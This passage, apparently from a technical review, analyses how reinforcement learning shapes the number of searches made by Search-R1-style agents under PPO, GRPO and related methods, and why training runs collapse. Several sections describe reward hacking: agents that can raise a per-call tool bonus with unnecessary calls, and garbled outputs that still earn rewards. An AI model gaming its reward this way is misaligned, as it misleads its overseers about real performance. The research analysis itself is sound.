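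When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained this agent, its average fell from 2.31 search turns to 1.72. The agent trained on the incomplete collection still made 2.23 turns when they tested it on the repaired one, so most of the difference came from training. The drop fits the idea that an unreliable tool encourages repeated searching. However, the three agents with other reward methods searched more after training on the repaired collection. When the group removed the unanswerable questions from training, the plain agent also searched more after training on the repaired collection (2.11) than on the original one (1.72). Because these results are inconsistent, random variation between training runs could matter as much as the missing documents.

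### When a working tool falls out of use

An answer-only reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep searching, even when searching is useful. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system in which a searching agent gathers material and writes reports that contribute to the final answer. In one variant, the searching agent trained on the correctness of that answer. The group measured its behavior every 100 steps on the same 1,000 questions:

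| Measure | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Episodes without a search | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Episodes with a final answer | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

At step 300, half of the episodes produced no final answer. If those episodes were counted as wrong, about 52% of the finished answers were correct, compared with 22% at step 400. Searching apparently led to better answers but often prevented the agent from finishing. An episode that skipped the search and finished could therefore receive a higher reward than one that searched and ran out of room before answering.

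That explanation is incomplete, because the system was still correct more often at step 300 than after it had stopped searching. The share of unfinished episodes may have grown further between the two measurements, until answering from memory became the better option. Training may also have become unstable. In either case, the reward favors searches that lead to a correct final answer, and finding a relevant document earns no reward without one.

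### Growth without results

The main problem for the explanation is still the two agents that searched more even though their search tool returned nothing. The base model's average rose by about 2.1 searches, more than three times the increase in the original Search-R1 plot. It averaged only about 1.25 searches at the checkpoint with its best test score, so reporting that checkpoint alone would have missed most of the increase.

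The searches may have been of some use. Search-R1 prompts the model to reason whenever it gets new information, so another search may lead it to write more reasoning, even if the result is empty. If that reasoning sometimes helps the model recall the answer, attempts with more searches will be correct more often, and training will reinforce them. Comparing the accuracy of attempts with one, two and three searches on the same questions would show whether this happened.

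The growth could also come from PPO itself, which produced more searches than GRPO even when the tool worked. Without search results, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model in *Search-R1* answered only 10.6% of Natural Questions correctly. At that accuracy, all five attempts in a GRPO group would be wrong for at least 57% of questions, and those questions would have no effect on the number of searches. Under PPO, they can still affect it, because a wrong answer has a negative advantage whenever PPO's estimate of the reward is above zero.

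If the estimates are too high, most advantages will be negative, and dividing by length will penalise long attempts less than short ones. The published PPO formula for Search-R1 divides by the number of tokens the model wrote, and Liu and colleagues found the same division in several widely used PPO programs. An agent could therefore learn to postpone a wrong answer by searching again.

Fatemi and colleagues tested a similar situation. They used PPO to train a small reasoning model on four mathematics problems that it always got wrong, and its responses became longer. But they predict longer responses when a setting called λ is below 1, which weakens the influence of the final reward on earlier tokens. Search-R1 sets λ to 1, where they predict noisier training and possibly a bias towards shorter responses. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the empty-tool runs without further assumptions.

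Finally, the growth could be partly random. If searches make no difference to the answer, the count rises in some updates and falls in others by chance, and nothing in the reward corrects it. Search-R1 penalises the model for moving away from its original behavior, but only weakly. The count grew in just two runs, both with PPO and on the same question set, so it is hard to distinguish random drift from a systematic bias. It didn't grow at all in the HotpotQA run with PPO, perhaps because nearly every episode contained exactly one search and training had no episodes with more searches to reinforce.

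Repeating the empty-tool runs with different random seeds would show whether the number of searches usually rises, and removing the division by length would test one likely cause of the increase. Until then, a rising number of searches under PPO is weak evidence that the extra searches help, unless accuracy on the same questions depends on them.

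## Which training choices decide how high the count goes?

Agents trained with PPO usually search more than agents trained with GRPO. Instruction-tuned models, hard questions and some rewards also raise the count. But when an episode allows only about three searches, each of these choices usually changes the average by less than one search. The experiment by Gao and colleagues showed that combining a high turn limit with hard questions has a much larger effect.

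Much of the evidence comes from the retrained Search-R1 agents of May 2026. Each combination of model size, starting version, algorithm and question set had only one run, so a difference between any two runs could be chance. However, each change can be compared across eight pairs of runs to see whether it has the same effect. The results appeared on *Research Blog*, whose author describes some posts as write-ups of experiments from about a year earlier and asks readers to treat them as informal lab notes.

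This table gives the average number of searches per question over six test sets, at the checkpoint where each agent scored best:

| Starting model | GRPO, Natural Questions | GRPO, HotpotQA | PPO, Natural Questions | PPO, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 2.51 |
| 7B base | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.19 | 1.80 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 1.68 | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.45 |

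### PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE

The 3B base model made about one search with either algorithm. In the other six pairs, the PPO agent searched more, by 0.13 to 0.84 searches. The gap was wider during training, when GRPO runs levelled off at one to two searches while most PPO runs climbed towards three. Two 7B runs with PPO peaked at about four.

A more controlled comparison gives the same order. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the Search-R1 setup and changed only the algorithm. They tested PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, an older method that uses the reward directly, without a second model or a group average to compare it with. On test questions, their 7B agents averaged 1.35 searches with REINFORCE, 1.44 with GRPO and 1.97 with PPO.

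The original Search-R1 agent, also a 7B model trained with PPO, went from about 1.4 searches to about 2.0. The GRPO and REINFORCE agents of Xu and colleagues finished near the bottom of that range. Some of Search-R1's increase may therefore depend on PPO, although the two groups used different prompts and counted searches on different questions.

The additional searches, about half a search per question, made almost no difference to accuracy. Xu and colleagues report average scores of 0.437 for REINFORCE, 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO, but the PPO figure is a plain average over seven benchmarks, while the other two give equal weight to single-fact and multi-hop questions. With equal weights, PPO scores 0.434.

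Xu and colleagues attribute the high search count under PPO to PPO's second model, whose estimates are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. Errors in these estimates may leave redundant searches unpenalized. Xu and colleagues did not examine the estimates to test this explanation.

*AutoSearch* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that an answer-only reward neither encourages nor discourages most of the extra PPO searches. When the reward also covered search efficiency, GRPO agents used about as many search steps as PPO agents, or slightly fewer.

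GRPO can also give the higher count. Song and colleagues compared it with Reinforce++, a variant of REINFORCE that also works without a second model, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each. The rewards were similar during training, but the GRPO agent wrote longer responses and retrieved more often. Both agents averaged about 59% on three test sets, where an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The GRPO agent scored higher on Bamboogle, which was not in the training data (56.0% to 50.4%), and lower on HotpotQA (60.5% to 64.8%). With only one run per algorithm, it is unclear whether the additional retrievals affected either result.

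Researchers have also changed how GRPO divides credit within an episode. *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that on test questions only its agent solved, the agent took 9.83 search turns and an ordinary GRPO agent took 11.55. But the GRPO agent failed all of these questions, and agents often search longest when they are failing. The KnowGPO agent itself took 10.85 turns on questions that neither agent solved, so the comparison probably overstates how much the new method shortens searches.

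### Branching after a tool's reply

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than GRPO with half the tool calls. This figure counts the calls made while running training episodes, many of which share their early steps, so it doesn't show that the trained agents search half as often.

The method, ARPO, relies on a measure of how unsure the model is about its next token, called entropy:

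H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. Dong and colleagues found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns a result, and that search results raise it more than code output does. They concluded that the model would learn most from trying alternatives at these points.

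For each question, ARPO produces 16 episodes in four steps:

1. The model starts eight separate episodes, and the software records the entropy of the first tokens in each.
2. After each tool reply, the model writes a few more tokens, and the software calculates how much the entropy has changed since the start (ΔH).
3. The software computes 0.5 + 0.2 × ΔH. If the result is above 0.5, it starts one or more additional continuations from that point.
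4. Branching stops once there are eight additional continuations. If the episodes end before that, the model runs complete new episodes to make up the number.

With these settings, any rise in entropy above its starting level triggers a branch. A follow-up, *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025), penalises repeated branching at consecutive uncertain steps so that one stretch of an episode does not use too many of the samples.

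Branching saves tool calls because each branch reuses the calls made before it split off. Suppose every finished episode contains four calls. With GRPO, 16 separate episodes require 64 calls. With ARPO, the eight initial episodes require 32, and eight branches that each start after the second call add 16, for a total of 48. Training then uses a quarter fewer calls, although every finished episode still contains four.

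Under the same assumption, sharing can save at most half the calls, and it saves that many only if every branch answers without using a tool again. ARPO saved about half in practice, which suggests that its episodes also contained fewer calls than the GRPO ones, unless nearly all the branches started very late. The reported comparison covers one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which could run code as well as search.

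Branching also lets the update compare answering with searching again after identical histories, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole episodes that may have differed from the first query onward. For example, two continuations might start from the same search result, with one answering immediately and getting it wrong while the other searches again and gets it right. The tokens before the branch belong to both episodes, so in effect they receive the average of the two advantages, while the tokens after it receive the advantage of their own episode.

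Accuracy was higher with ARPO than with GRPO. Averaged over ten tasks in mathematics and question answering, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.3 with ARPO and 56.5 with GRPO. On the harder GAIA benchmark, a 14B model scored 43.7% with ARPO and 36.9% with GRPO.

### Small models and models that never start searching

Among the retrained Search-R1 agents, the number of searches rose faster and higher in the 7B models than in the 3B models. The 3B base model stayed at 1.0 searches throughout training with GRPO. Xu and colleagues also found that a 3B model made exactly one search on every test set with all three algorithms. They suggest that it is too weak at following instructions and reasoning over many steps to explore longer searches.

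Size can't fully explain the low count, because the instruction-tuned 3B model reached 2.51 searches with PPO, more than any 7B agent in the table. It averaged 1.73 searches across both algorithms and both question sets, close to the 7B base model's 1.85. The low count seems to be specific to small base models.

A small reward for correct format may be enough to solve it. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin and colleagues gave the 3B base model 0.2 points for a wrong answer in the correct format and took 0.2 off a correct answer in the wrong format. With PPO, its average score rose from 0.174 to 0.308 on four multi-hop benchmarks, but only from 0.476 to 0.498 on three mostly single-fact benchmarks. Learning to make a second search would produce this pattern. But Jin and colleagues do not report search counts for this comparison,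 so the model may instead have become better at using the results of a single search.

Some models need help to start searching. Song and colleagues found that without the first training stage, which rewards searching itself, their Llama model answered without any searches. The Qwen model in *Search-R1*, by contrast, already searched before training.

The reasoning model that struggled to call the search engine at 7 billion parameters also has a larger relative, a 14B model from the same family, which Jin and colleagues found could learn to search with both PPO and GRPO. It still scored lower than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B, with 0.432 against 0.459 under PPO and 0.321 against 0.491 under GRPO. They think the general-purpose model may write better queries.

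### Partial credit and payment per call

The answer reward can affect how much an agent writes. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with each of three rewards: one for an exact match with the reference answer, one for any answer that contains it, and the F1 score, which gives partial credit. The F1 reward led to the longest responses and the exact-match reward to the shortest. On three test sets, the F1 agent averaged 60.6% and the exact-match agent 39.7%.

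Partial credit may help early in training, when a model seldom matches a reference exactly but often gets some of the words right, because it distinguishes between attempts that exact match would treat as equally wrong. But the three rewards also had different scales: answers scored from 0 to 1 with F1 and from −1 to 1 with the other two. The 2-point deduction for bad format was therefore twice as large relative to the range of answer scores in the F1 run, which could also have affected the result.

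Xu and colleagues found the opposite. With PPO and a 7B model, the F1 reward produced an average exact-match score of 0.391, compared with 0.422 for the exact-match reward. Their F1 agent increasingly avoided answering. In their setup, an episode without an answer scored 0, the same as one with a wrong answer. Song and colleagues required an answer as part of the correct format and deducted 2 points if it was missing. This difference could explain much of the disagreement.

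When Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for an episode without a search and another 0.1 for an episode without an answer, the F1 agent's score rose to 0.429. Like the first stage of R1-Searcher, the search penalty affects only whether the agent searches at all.

Other rewards push the count up directly. Dong and colleagues add 0.1 to a correct answer if the agent used both search and code. *LexiHorizon* (2026) pays for each tool call, up to 30, but only if the answer earns some credit:

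bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward

A fully correct answer has an answer reward of 0.9. The total reward rises to 0.945 with ten calls and 1.035 with 30. An agent gets no bonus for its calls if it answers wrongly, but it can increase its reward by making unnecessary calls on a question it gets right.

GRPO's formula can enlarge the effect of the bonus, which is small next to the answer reward. Suppose eight attempts at a question are all correct, four with ten calls and four with 30. Without the bonus, every advantage would be zero. With it, the mean reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so the longer attempts have an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Correct and incorrect attempts would differ by just as much in a group where half succeed. On questions the agent always answers correctly, training would then only encourage more calls.

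### Harder, more varied and more numerous questions

Song and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how many attempts an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a search tool needed to get it right. More than half of the questions in their second training stage took more than 20 attempts. When they replaced these difficult questions with ones that took 10 to 20 attempts, the agent retrieved less often and wrote shorter responses, and its average score fell from 60.8% to 58.8%.

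Some of the difference in retrievals may come from which questions were in each batch, since the counts were recorded during training. This explanation is weaker for the comparison of question sets, where an agent trained on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA retrieved more than agents trained on either one alone. If all three agents had treated each kind of question the same way, the count for the agent trained on both would have fallen between the other two.

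The mixture also gave the best average score, 60.6%, compared with 54.6% for HotpotQA alone and 43.6% for 2WikiMultiHopQA alone. The agent trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA earned higher rewards in training than the HotpotQA agent, which suggests it overfit to a narrow set of questions. However, each set supplies only about half of the mixture's questions, so the agents trained on one set may also have had less training in which to increase their searches. Each curve comes from a single run.

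The Search-R1 agents from May 2026 made about 0.2 more searches on average when trained on HotpotQA than when trained on Natural Questions, and the difference was between 0.13 and 0.30 on every one of the six test sets. The table above shows that the increase came entirely from the instruction-tuned models, which made about 0.5 more searches on average. The 3B base model's count did not change, and the 7B base model searched less, by 0.05 with GRPO and 0.39 with PPO.

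Multi-hop training questions don't reliably raise the number of searches when the limit is low. Some of the differences could be due to chance, since each pair has only one run per question set. The base and instruction-tuned models may also differ in how often they try a second search early in training, which determines how much the multi-hop questions can reinforce that behavior.

A model also needs enough training questions to learn to search consistently. Jin and colleagues trained the 3B base model on random subsets of different sizes. With PPO, the model never learned to search in a meaningful way from a single question, and training was unstable with ten. With 100 or 1,000 questions, the number of searches became stable. The average score was 0.143 with one question, 0.295 with 100, 0.373 with 1,000 and 0.384 with 10,000. GRPO gave similar results. The smallest sets produced the highest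 training rewards, probably because the model could memorise the answers instead of searching for them.

### Telling the model its limit

Search-R1 does not tell the model its search limit, but some of the May 2026 runs put the limit of three searches into the prompt. All of them used the instruction-tuned 3B model and a reward that included format:

| Training | Searches, limit not stated | Searches, limit stated | Score, limit not stated | Score, limit stated |
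|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Natural Questions | 1.14 | 1.58 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, HotpotQA | 1.40 | 1.55 | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| PPO, Natural Questions | 3.67 | 2.24 | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| PPO, HotpotQA | 3.98 | 1.80 | 0.403 | 0.329 |

Stating the limit moved all four search counts closer to two, raising them with GRPO and lowering them with PPO. Accuracy changed little except in the PPO run on HotpotQA, where the agent made about two fewer searches and its score fell by more than seven percentage points, so many of the searches it dropped were probably useful. In the PPO run on Natural Questions, the agent made 1.4 fewer searches without losing accuracy.

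Each figure comes from one run, and the PPO counts seem to vary widely. In the main comparison, the same model averaged 1.75 searches after training with PPO on Natural Questions and 2.51 after training on HotpotQA, even though it had not been told the limit. Those averages are 1.5 to 1.9 searches lower than the ones here. The format reward might explain the gap, but the GRPO counts did not rise similarly. If the gap is mostly due to chance, the drop after stating the limit could be largely due to chance too.

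The limit was also the same in every episode, so the model could not learn to search differently under different limits. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a method that assigns the agent a search budget and shows it how many searches remain at each step. When none remain, the agent can still reason but has to answer without searching again. The budget sets the maximum count, and training has to teach the agent when a remaining search is worth using.

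## Why do the curves level off or collapse?

The number of searches can stop rising because the agent has reached a limit on searches or text, because further searches no longer improve its answers, or because the run is failing. In a failing run, the count may stay flat for a while and then drop to zero. The curve alone often doesn't show which cause applies, but changing the limit or checking other measurements from the same run usually does.

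### Raising the limit

Zhao and colleagues trained an agent with a plain outcome reward under limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, then tested each version under all four limits. The table shows the tests with the lowest and highest limits:

| Limit in training | Searches, test limit 4 | Searches, test limit 32 | Accuracy, test limit 4 | Accuracy, test limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
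| 8 | 2.96 | 4.01 | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 16 | 2.35 | 2.52 | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| 32 | 2.74 | 5.40 | 22.1% | 43.3% |

The agent trained with a limit of four searches didn't search more when it was allowed many more, so the limit wasn't restricting it in the test. The agent trained with a limit of eight made about four searches per question when allowed to, and limiting it to four cut its accuracy by more than half.

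Raising the limit only in the test can't show what an agent would have learned with a higher limit in training. Another agent in the same study earned a reward for each search that made the correct answer more probable. Trained with a limit of four turns, it averaged 3.00 searches, apparently the most that four turns allow. It still averaged 3.00 when the test limit rose to 16, probably because it had learned to stop at three searches under the old limit.

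A higher limit in training didn't reliably produce more searches either, since the agent trained with a limit of 16 turns searched less than the one trained with eight. Even with 32 turns, the average was only 5.40 searches (the text of the paper gives about eight). Zhao and colleagues note that eight searches are nearly always enough for standard multi-hop questions. Accuracy was also lower with every higher training limit, which they attribute to unstable training. Some of these counts may therefore come from runs that had already begun to deteriorate.

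### Averages that flatten below the limit

A limit on searches per episode can flatten the average even if most episodes don't reach it. Suppose the limit is ten. An agent makes three searches on the easier half of the questions, and on the harder half it would make 12 if the software didn't stop it at ten, so the average is 6.5. If training then teaches the agent to attempt 15 searches on the harder half, the average is still 6.5. The flat line, well below ten, could be mistaken for a sign that the agent has found the right number of searches. The share of episodes that end at the limit, here one half, would show that the limit is holding the average down.

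A token limit also restricts how many searches fit in an episode. In Search-R1, an episode can contain 4,096 tokens, with up to 500 for each stretch of model text and 500 for each set of search results. Three searches and an answer can take 3,500 tokens plus the prompt, which just fits. Nine searches and an answer could take 9,500. Raising the limit on actions to ten would therefore give little additional room to an agent that writes at length, though one that writes briefly could search several more times.

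### What levels off in Search Self-play?

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to write questions and to answer them. To write a question, the model starts from a known answer, searches for related facts and writes a question that leads to the answer. The software then checks that a model can answer the question from the documents the writer found, mixed with four irrelevant ones. If so, the model tries five times to answer it by searching. It earns a reward for each correct answer, while the writer's reward is the share of attempts that fail.

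In the run that Lu and colleagues plot, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B base, the answering model's number of searches rises steadily, but its accuracy on the test questions begins to level off. They attribute the leveling off partly to the limit of ten searches per episode, which they had set to save computing resources, and expect that a higher limit would bring further gains.

The limit could make accuracy level off without flattening the search count if it mostly cuts off episodes on the hardest questions. If it were stopping most episodes, the search count should flatten too. Accuracy could also level off because the remaining test questions are hard for other reasons, such as facts missing from the stored copy of Wikipedia. Repeating the run with a limit of 20 would test whether the limit is responsible.

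Another language model rated the questions from later in training as harder, so the agent may have searched more because its questions required it.

### Settled or stuck?

If the number of searches levels off without hitting a limit, more searches may no longer improve accuracy. Another possibility is that the model searches the same number of times in every attempt, so training can't reinforce an extra search even if it would help.

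The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which tends to stay at one search under GRPO, appears to be stuck in this way. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with a method that penalises updates that make successful attempts less likely. In a second version, they discouraged the agent from answering too soon by weakening this penalty for the final answer until the agent averaged two valid searches.

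The average score rose from 0.360 with the first version to 0.440 with the second. Almost all of the gain came on the four multi-hop benchmarks, where the average rose from 0.240 to 0.372. On the three mostly single-fact benchmarks, it rose from 0.520 to 0.530. We would expect this pattern if a second search had been worth making all along and the model had rarely tried it.

### Signs that a run is failing

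The number of searches can also stay flat just before a run collapses. Deng and colleagues trained the 3B base and instruction-tuned models with ordinary GRPO and tracked entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. Before the collapse, entropy rose slowly and then sharply, while response length and the frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant. Their GRPO runs collapsed within 300 steps at both model sizes, whether they started from base or instruction-tuned models.

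In most runs of the retrained Search-R1 agents of May 2026, accuracy and the number of searches peaked, usually between steps 50 and 200, and later crashed. Searches fell to zero because the models stopped producing valid search tags. Some models filled their entire response with exclamation marks. For others, the scoring program recorded "and" as the answer to every question. The word probably comes from the instructions, which have "and" between the opening and closing answer tags.

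Unlike the models that went back to answering from memory when random search results misled them, a collapsed model usually can't answer at all.

Before that point, a model can produce nonsense and still earn rewards. One agent, asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law is, began reasoning in ordinary English but then produced fragments of code and words in several scripts. After four invalid attempts, it answered "Donald Trump" and received the reward. In the same run, 88 correct responses contained more than 30 non-Latin characters.

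A model can give a correct answer without reasoning well, by recalling it from memory, finding it in a retrieved passage, or guessing correctly when the question offers two options. These answers earn the same reward as well-reasoned ones. If a garbled attempt succeeds where others fail, GRPO makes its garbled tokens more probable. Accuracy therefore drops only after the model's text has started to degrade, and the search count also changes late if the model can still write a query between the right tags.

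The reward can rise while training is failing. In one variant of Search Self-play, Lu and colleagues deducted 0.1 points from the question writer for each question that failed the checks. Its questions became more random and almost none passed, but the answering model's reward rose because it kept training on a small pool of old questions.

### Does PPO prevent collapse?

Jin and colleagues found that the reward collapsed under GRPO after many steps but stayed stable under PPO, so they recommend PPO. However, most of the agents retrained in May 2026 eventually collapsed under either algorithm.

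Jin and colleagues evaluated their 7B base model after all 500 steps of PPO training. It scored 0.431, so it can't have collapsed by then. The timing of the evaluation therefore doesn't fully explain the stable result.

The two sets of runs also differ in their training questions. Jin and colleagues combined Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while each retrained agent used only one of them. With equal batch sizes and training lengths, training on one set repeats each question about twice as often. Zhao and colleagues found signs that this repetition matters when they compared sets of 9,000, 15,000 and 45,000 questions, using about the same amount of training for each. At least one of their four methods collapsed in the second half of training with each of the smaller sets, while two had smoother curves with the largest. But all four methods were based on GRPO, so the effect on PPO is uncertain.

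The two projects also tracked different things. Jin and colleagues judged stability from the training reward, which can stay high while the reasoning deteriorates. The later project tracked search counts and accuracy on six test sets. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement, since PPO evidently can remain stable for 500 steps but isn't guaranteed to.

### Why GRPO runs become unstable

Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to training that penalizes correct steps in wrong episodes. An agent may send a good first query and then misread the results. Because every token in the episode gets the same negative advantage, the update also discourages the good query. By step 140 in one of their runs, about 60% of wrong episodes began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct episode.

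If correct and wrong episodes share a query, the rewards and penalties on it should roughly cancel. But according to a mathematical analysis by Deng and colleagues, the penalties can outweigh the rewards when the wrong episodes closely resemble the correct ones and the model assigns the wrong ones a low probability. The model then becomes less likely to write the good query. As it assigns lower probabilities to its own text, the penalties grow stronger and the decline speeds up.

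In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the probability of correct responses fell from about step 60, even as the reward kept rising, and dropped sharply after step 120. To check the cause, they took models from different points in training and applied single updates on individual questions. With models from steps 120 to 140, more than half of the updates made the correct responses less probable.

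The stronger their penalty against such decreases, the longer training stayed stable. Training collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a weak one. With a penalty 20 times as strong as the weak one, it was still stable at step 500. This supports their explanation, but a penalty that restricts updates could also stabilise training if the collapse had another cause.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues also fits this account. They trained the 7B base model with one, three or five attempts per question, and the average scores were 0.410, 0.363 and 0.350 respectively. With more attempts, the model learned faster but was at greater risk of collapse. With only one attempt, the algorithm becomes REINFORCE. A wrong answer then earns a reward of zero, which doesn't change the model's behaviour, so it can't penalise a good query. PPO does penalise wrong episodes, which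 may be one reason it can collapse too.

Other researchers propose different causes. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) proposes a growing mismatch between the updated model and the slightly older one that produced the episodes. Penalizing this mismatch raised accuracy by 10.6 points over Search-R1. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists other possible causes, including numerical errors and rewards that are too rare, and warns that the penalty used by Deng and colleagues may limit exploration. These causes could operate together, and no comparison has yet established how much each contributes.

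### Choosing the best checkpoint

Groups save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often report results only for the best one. Suppose two agents have these scores and search counts:

| Training step | Agent A: score | Agent A: searches | Agent B: score | Agent B: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
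| 400 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.41 | 2.0 |

A paper that reports only the best checkpoint would give both agents a score of 0.41 and 2.0 searches. Readers would not see that agent A later stopped working, or that its search count kept rising after its accuracy peaked.

This is a reasonable and common way to choose a model for use. Jin and colleagues used the final checkpoint if training remained stable and the last stable one otherwise. Deng and colleagues used the resulting GRPO scores as their baseline and acknowledge that this favors GRPO. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked in the first half of training and then declined.

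The search counts for the retrained agents in the previous section are hard to compare because each average comes from the agent's best checkpoint, and those checkpoints can come from different training steps. If a GRPO run peaks earlier than a PPO run, the GRPO agent has had less time to increase its searches, and part of the gap comes from measuring the two agents at different steps. The project also chose the checkpoints by their accuracy on the same six test sets it used for its reported scores, which makes those scores somewhat too high.

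### When long searches run out of context

*LexiHorizon* (October 2026) attributes the instability of much longer searches to three problems: episodes run out of context before the agent answers, old search results interfere with new ones, and a reward for the answer gives too little incentive to keep exploring. Its agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, searches the live web with a search engine that is sensitive to wording, so it often has to rephrase a query several times.

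The remedy combines a bonus for tool calls with a context of 128,000 tokens and a rule that keeps only the last five tool results in full. The model can still read all its earlier reasoning and queries, but a short marker replaces each older result. Removing either of the two context measures lowered accuracy:

| Context limit | Tool results kept in full | Accuracy on xBench-DeepSearch | Episodes with a valid answer |
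|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | Last five | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| 64,000 tokens | Last five | 22.8% | 67.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | All | 49.6% | 96.0% |

With the smaller context, episodes kept running into the length limit. Response length and tool use then fell sharply, and the reward dropped to nearly zero. On a plot of tool calls alone, this drop would look like the one in agents that learned to stop sooner, but the reward rose in those agents.

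The 64,000-token limit was too small, which is odd because 95% of the full system's episodes ended with fewer than about 28,000 tokens in the context. The limit may count older results even after the software has removed them. Removing them shortened the context by 79% overall, so an average final context of 19,000 tokens would have been roughly 92,000 without the removal, which is above the smaller limit but below the larger one.

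With the larger context, removing old results lengthened the searches. The agent trained this way averaged 54.9 tool calls per question in tests, compared with 29.5 for one trained with all results kept in full. During training, its tool calls rose and gradually levelled off while the reward kept improving. When old results were not removed, the reward stayed mostly flat.

Both agents trained with the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't directly explain the difference. The difference probably comes from having more room in the context. Without the rule, the longest 5% of episodes ended with more than about 120,000 tokens in the context, close to the limit.

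The agent may have made some of the additional calls to recover lost information. In 55 test episodes, the software removed a result containing evidence for the answer. The agent had already recorded that evidence in its reasoning in 44 of them. In the other 11, all of which had more than 40 tool calls, the evidence was lost and the agent may have had to search for it again.

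## Do trained agents search more where the question needs it?

Most trained agents search more on multi-hop questions than on questions that need a single fact. But they also search for facts they could give without searching, and skip searches they need. There is little evidence that training improves their decisions about when to search as much as it increases the number of searches.

A training curve of the average can't separate the two. In this invented example, half of the questions need one fact and half need several:

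| Agent | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| After training, with a general habit of searching more | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| After training, with better judgment | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Counting searches separately for each type of question, before and after training, would show whether training adds more searches on multi-hop questions than on simpler ones. The counts from before training are needed because the agent in this example already searched more on multi-hop questions then. Even if the gap grows, the extra searches on the harder questions could be wasted. A fuller test would also check whether the agent searches for facts it already knows and whether it stops once it has enough evidence.

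### Three sets of Search-R1 agents

The sixteen retrained Search-R1 agents of May 2026 averaged 1.40 searches per question on three single-fact test sets and 1.89 on three multi-hop sets. All eight 7B agents made 0.62 to 0.87 more searches on the multi-hop questions. The four 3B base agents made one search on nearly every question. Of the four instruction-tuned 3B agents, three made 0.54 to 0.60 more searches on multi-hop questions, and one searched about equally often on both kinds.

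*AutoSearch* and *SAAS* also give counts for Search-R1 agents on each test set. Averaging them in the same way gives the following, with the single-fact figure before the multi-hop one:

| Starting model | Agents of May 2026 | AutoSearch | SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.29 and 1.76 | Not tested |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 1.52 and 1.95 | 1.70 and 2.12 | 1.22 and 1.65 |
| 7B base | 1.49 and 2.20 | 1.93 and 2.79 | Not tested |
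| 7B instruction-tuned | 1.58 and 2.41 | 1.83 and 2.64 | 1.20 and 1.29 |

(The multi-hop test sets differ slightly between the projects.)

The 3B base agent in *AutoSearch* searched more on multi-hop questions, so small base models can learn this. In *SAAS*, the number of searches barely differed between single-hop and multi-hop questions for the 7B agent, but it did differ for the 3B agent. Model size therefore predicts this behavior less reliably than the May 2026 agents alone would suggest, and differences between individual runs probably matter a good deal.

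The limit on searches may also hide some of the adaptation. According to the write-up of the May 2026 runs, a strongly adaptive agent would make one search on an easy question and four on a MuSiQue question. But the runs allowed only four turns, which normally leaves room for three searches, and one of the 7B agents already averaged 2.87 on multi-hop questions. Across all sixteen agents, MuSiQue questions received about two searches each, no more than 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, although some MuSiQue questions require four facts. In DeepResearcher, which allowed ten tool calls, the count kept rising longest on four-hop questions.

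### One setting for every question?

The same author concludes that these models have one overall setting for how often to search, and don't decide question by question whether another search is worthwhile. One reason is that training on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions raised the average number of searches on every test set, including those with single-fact questions.

If training gave each agent a single search setting, the agent would make the same number of searches on every question. This describes the 3B base agents but not the 7B ones. Training changes how much the 7B agents search overall, but the gap between single-fact and multi-hop questions stays about the same. The instruction-tuned 7B agent trained with PPO made 0.50 more searches on single-fact questions and 0.47 more on multi-hop questions when it was trained on HotpotQA rather than Natural Questions. Across all the 7B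 agents, the average gap was 0.77 searches after training on Natural Questions and 0.78 after training on HotpotQA.

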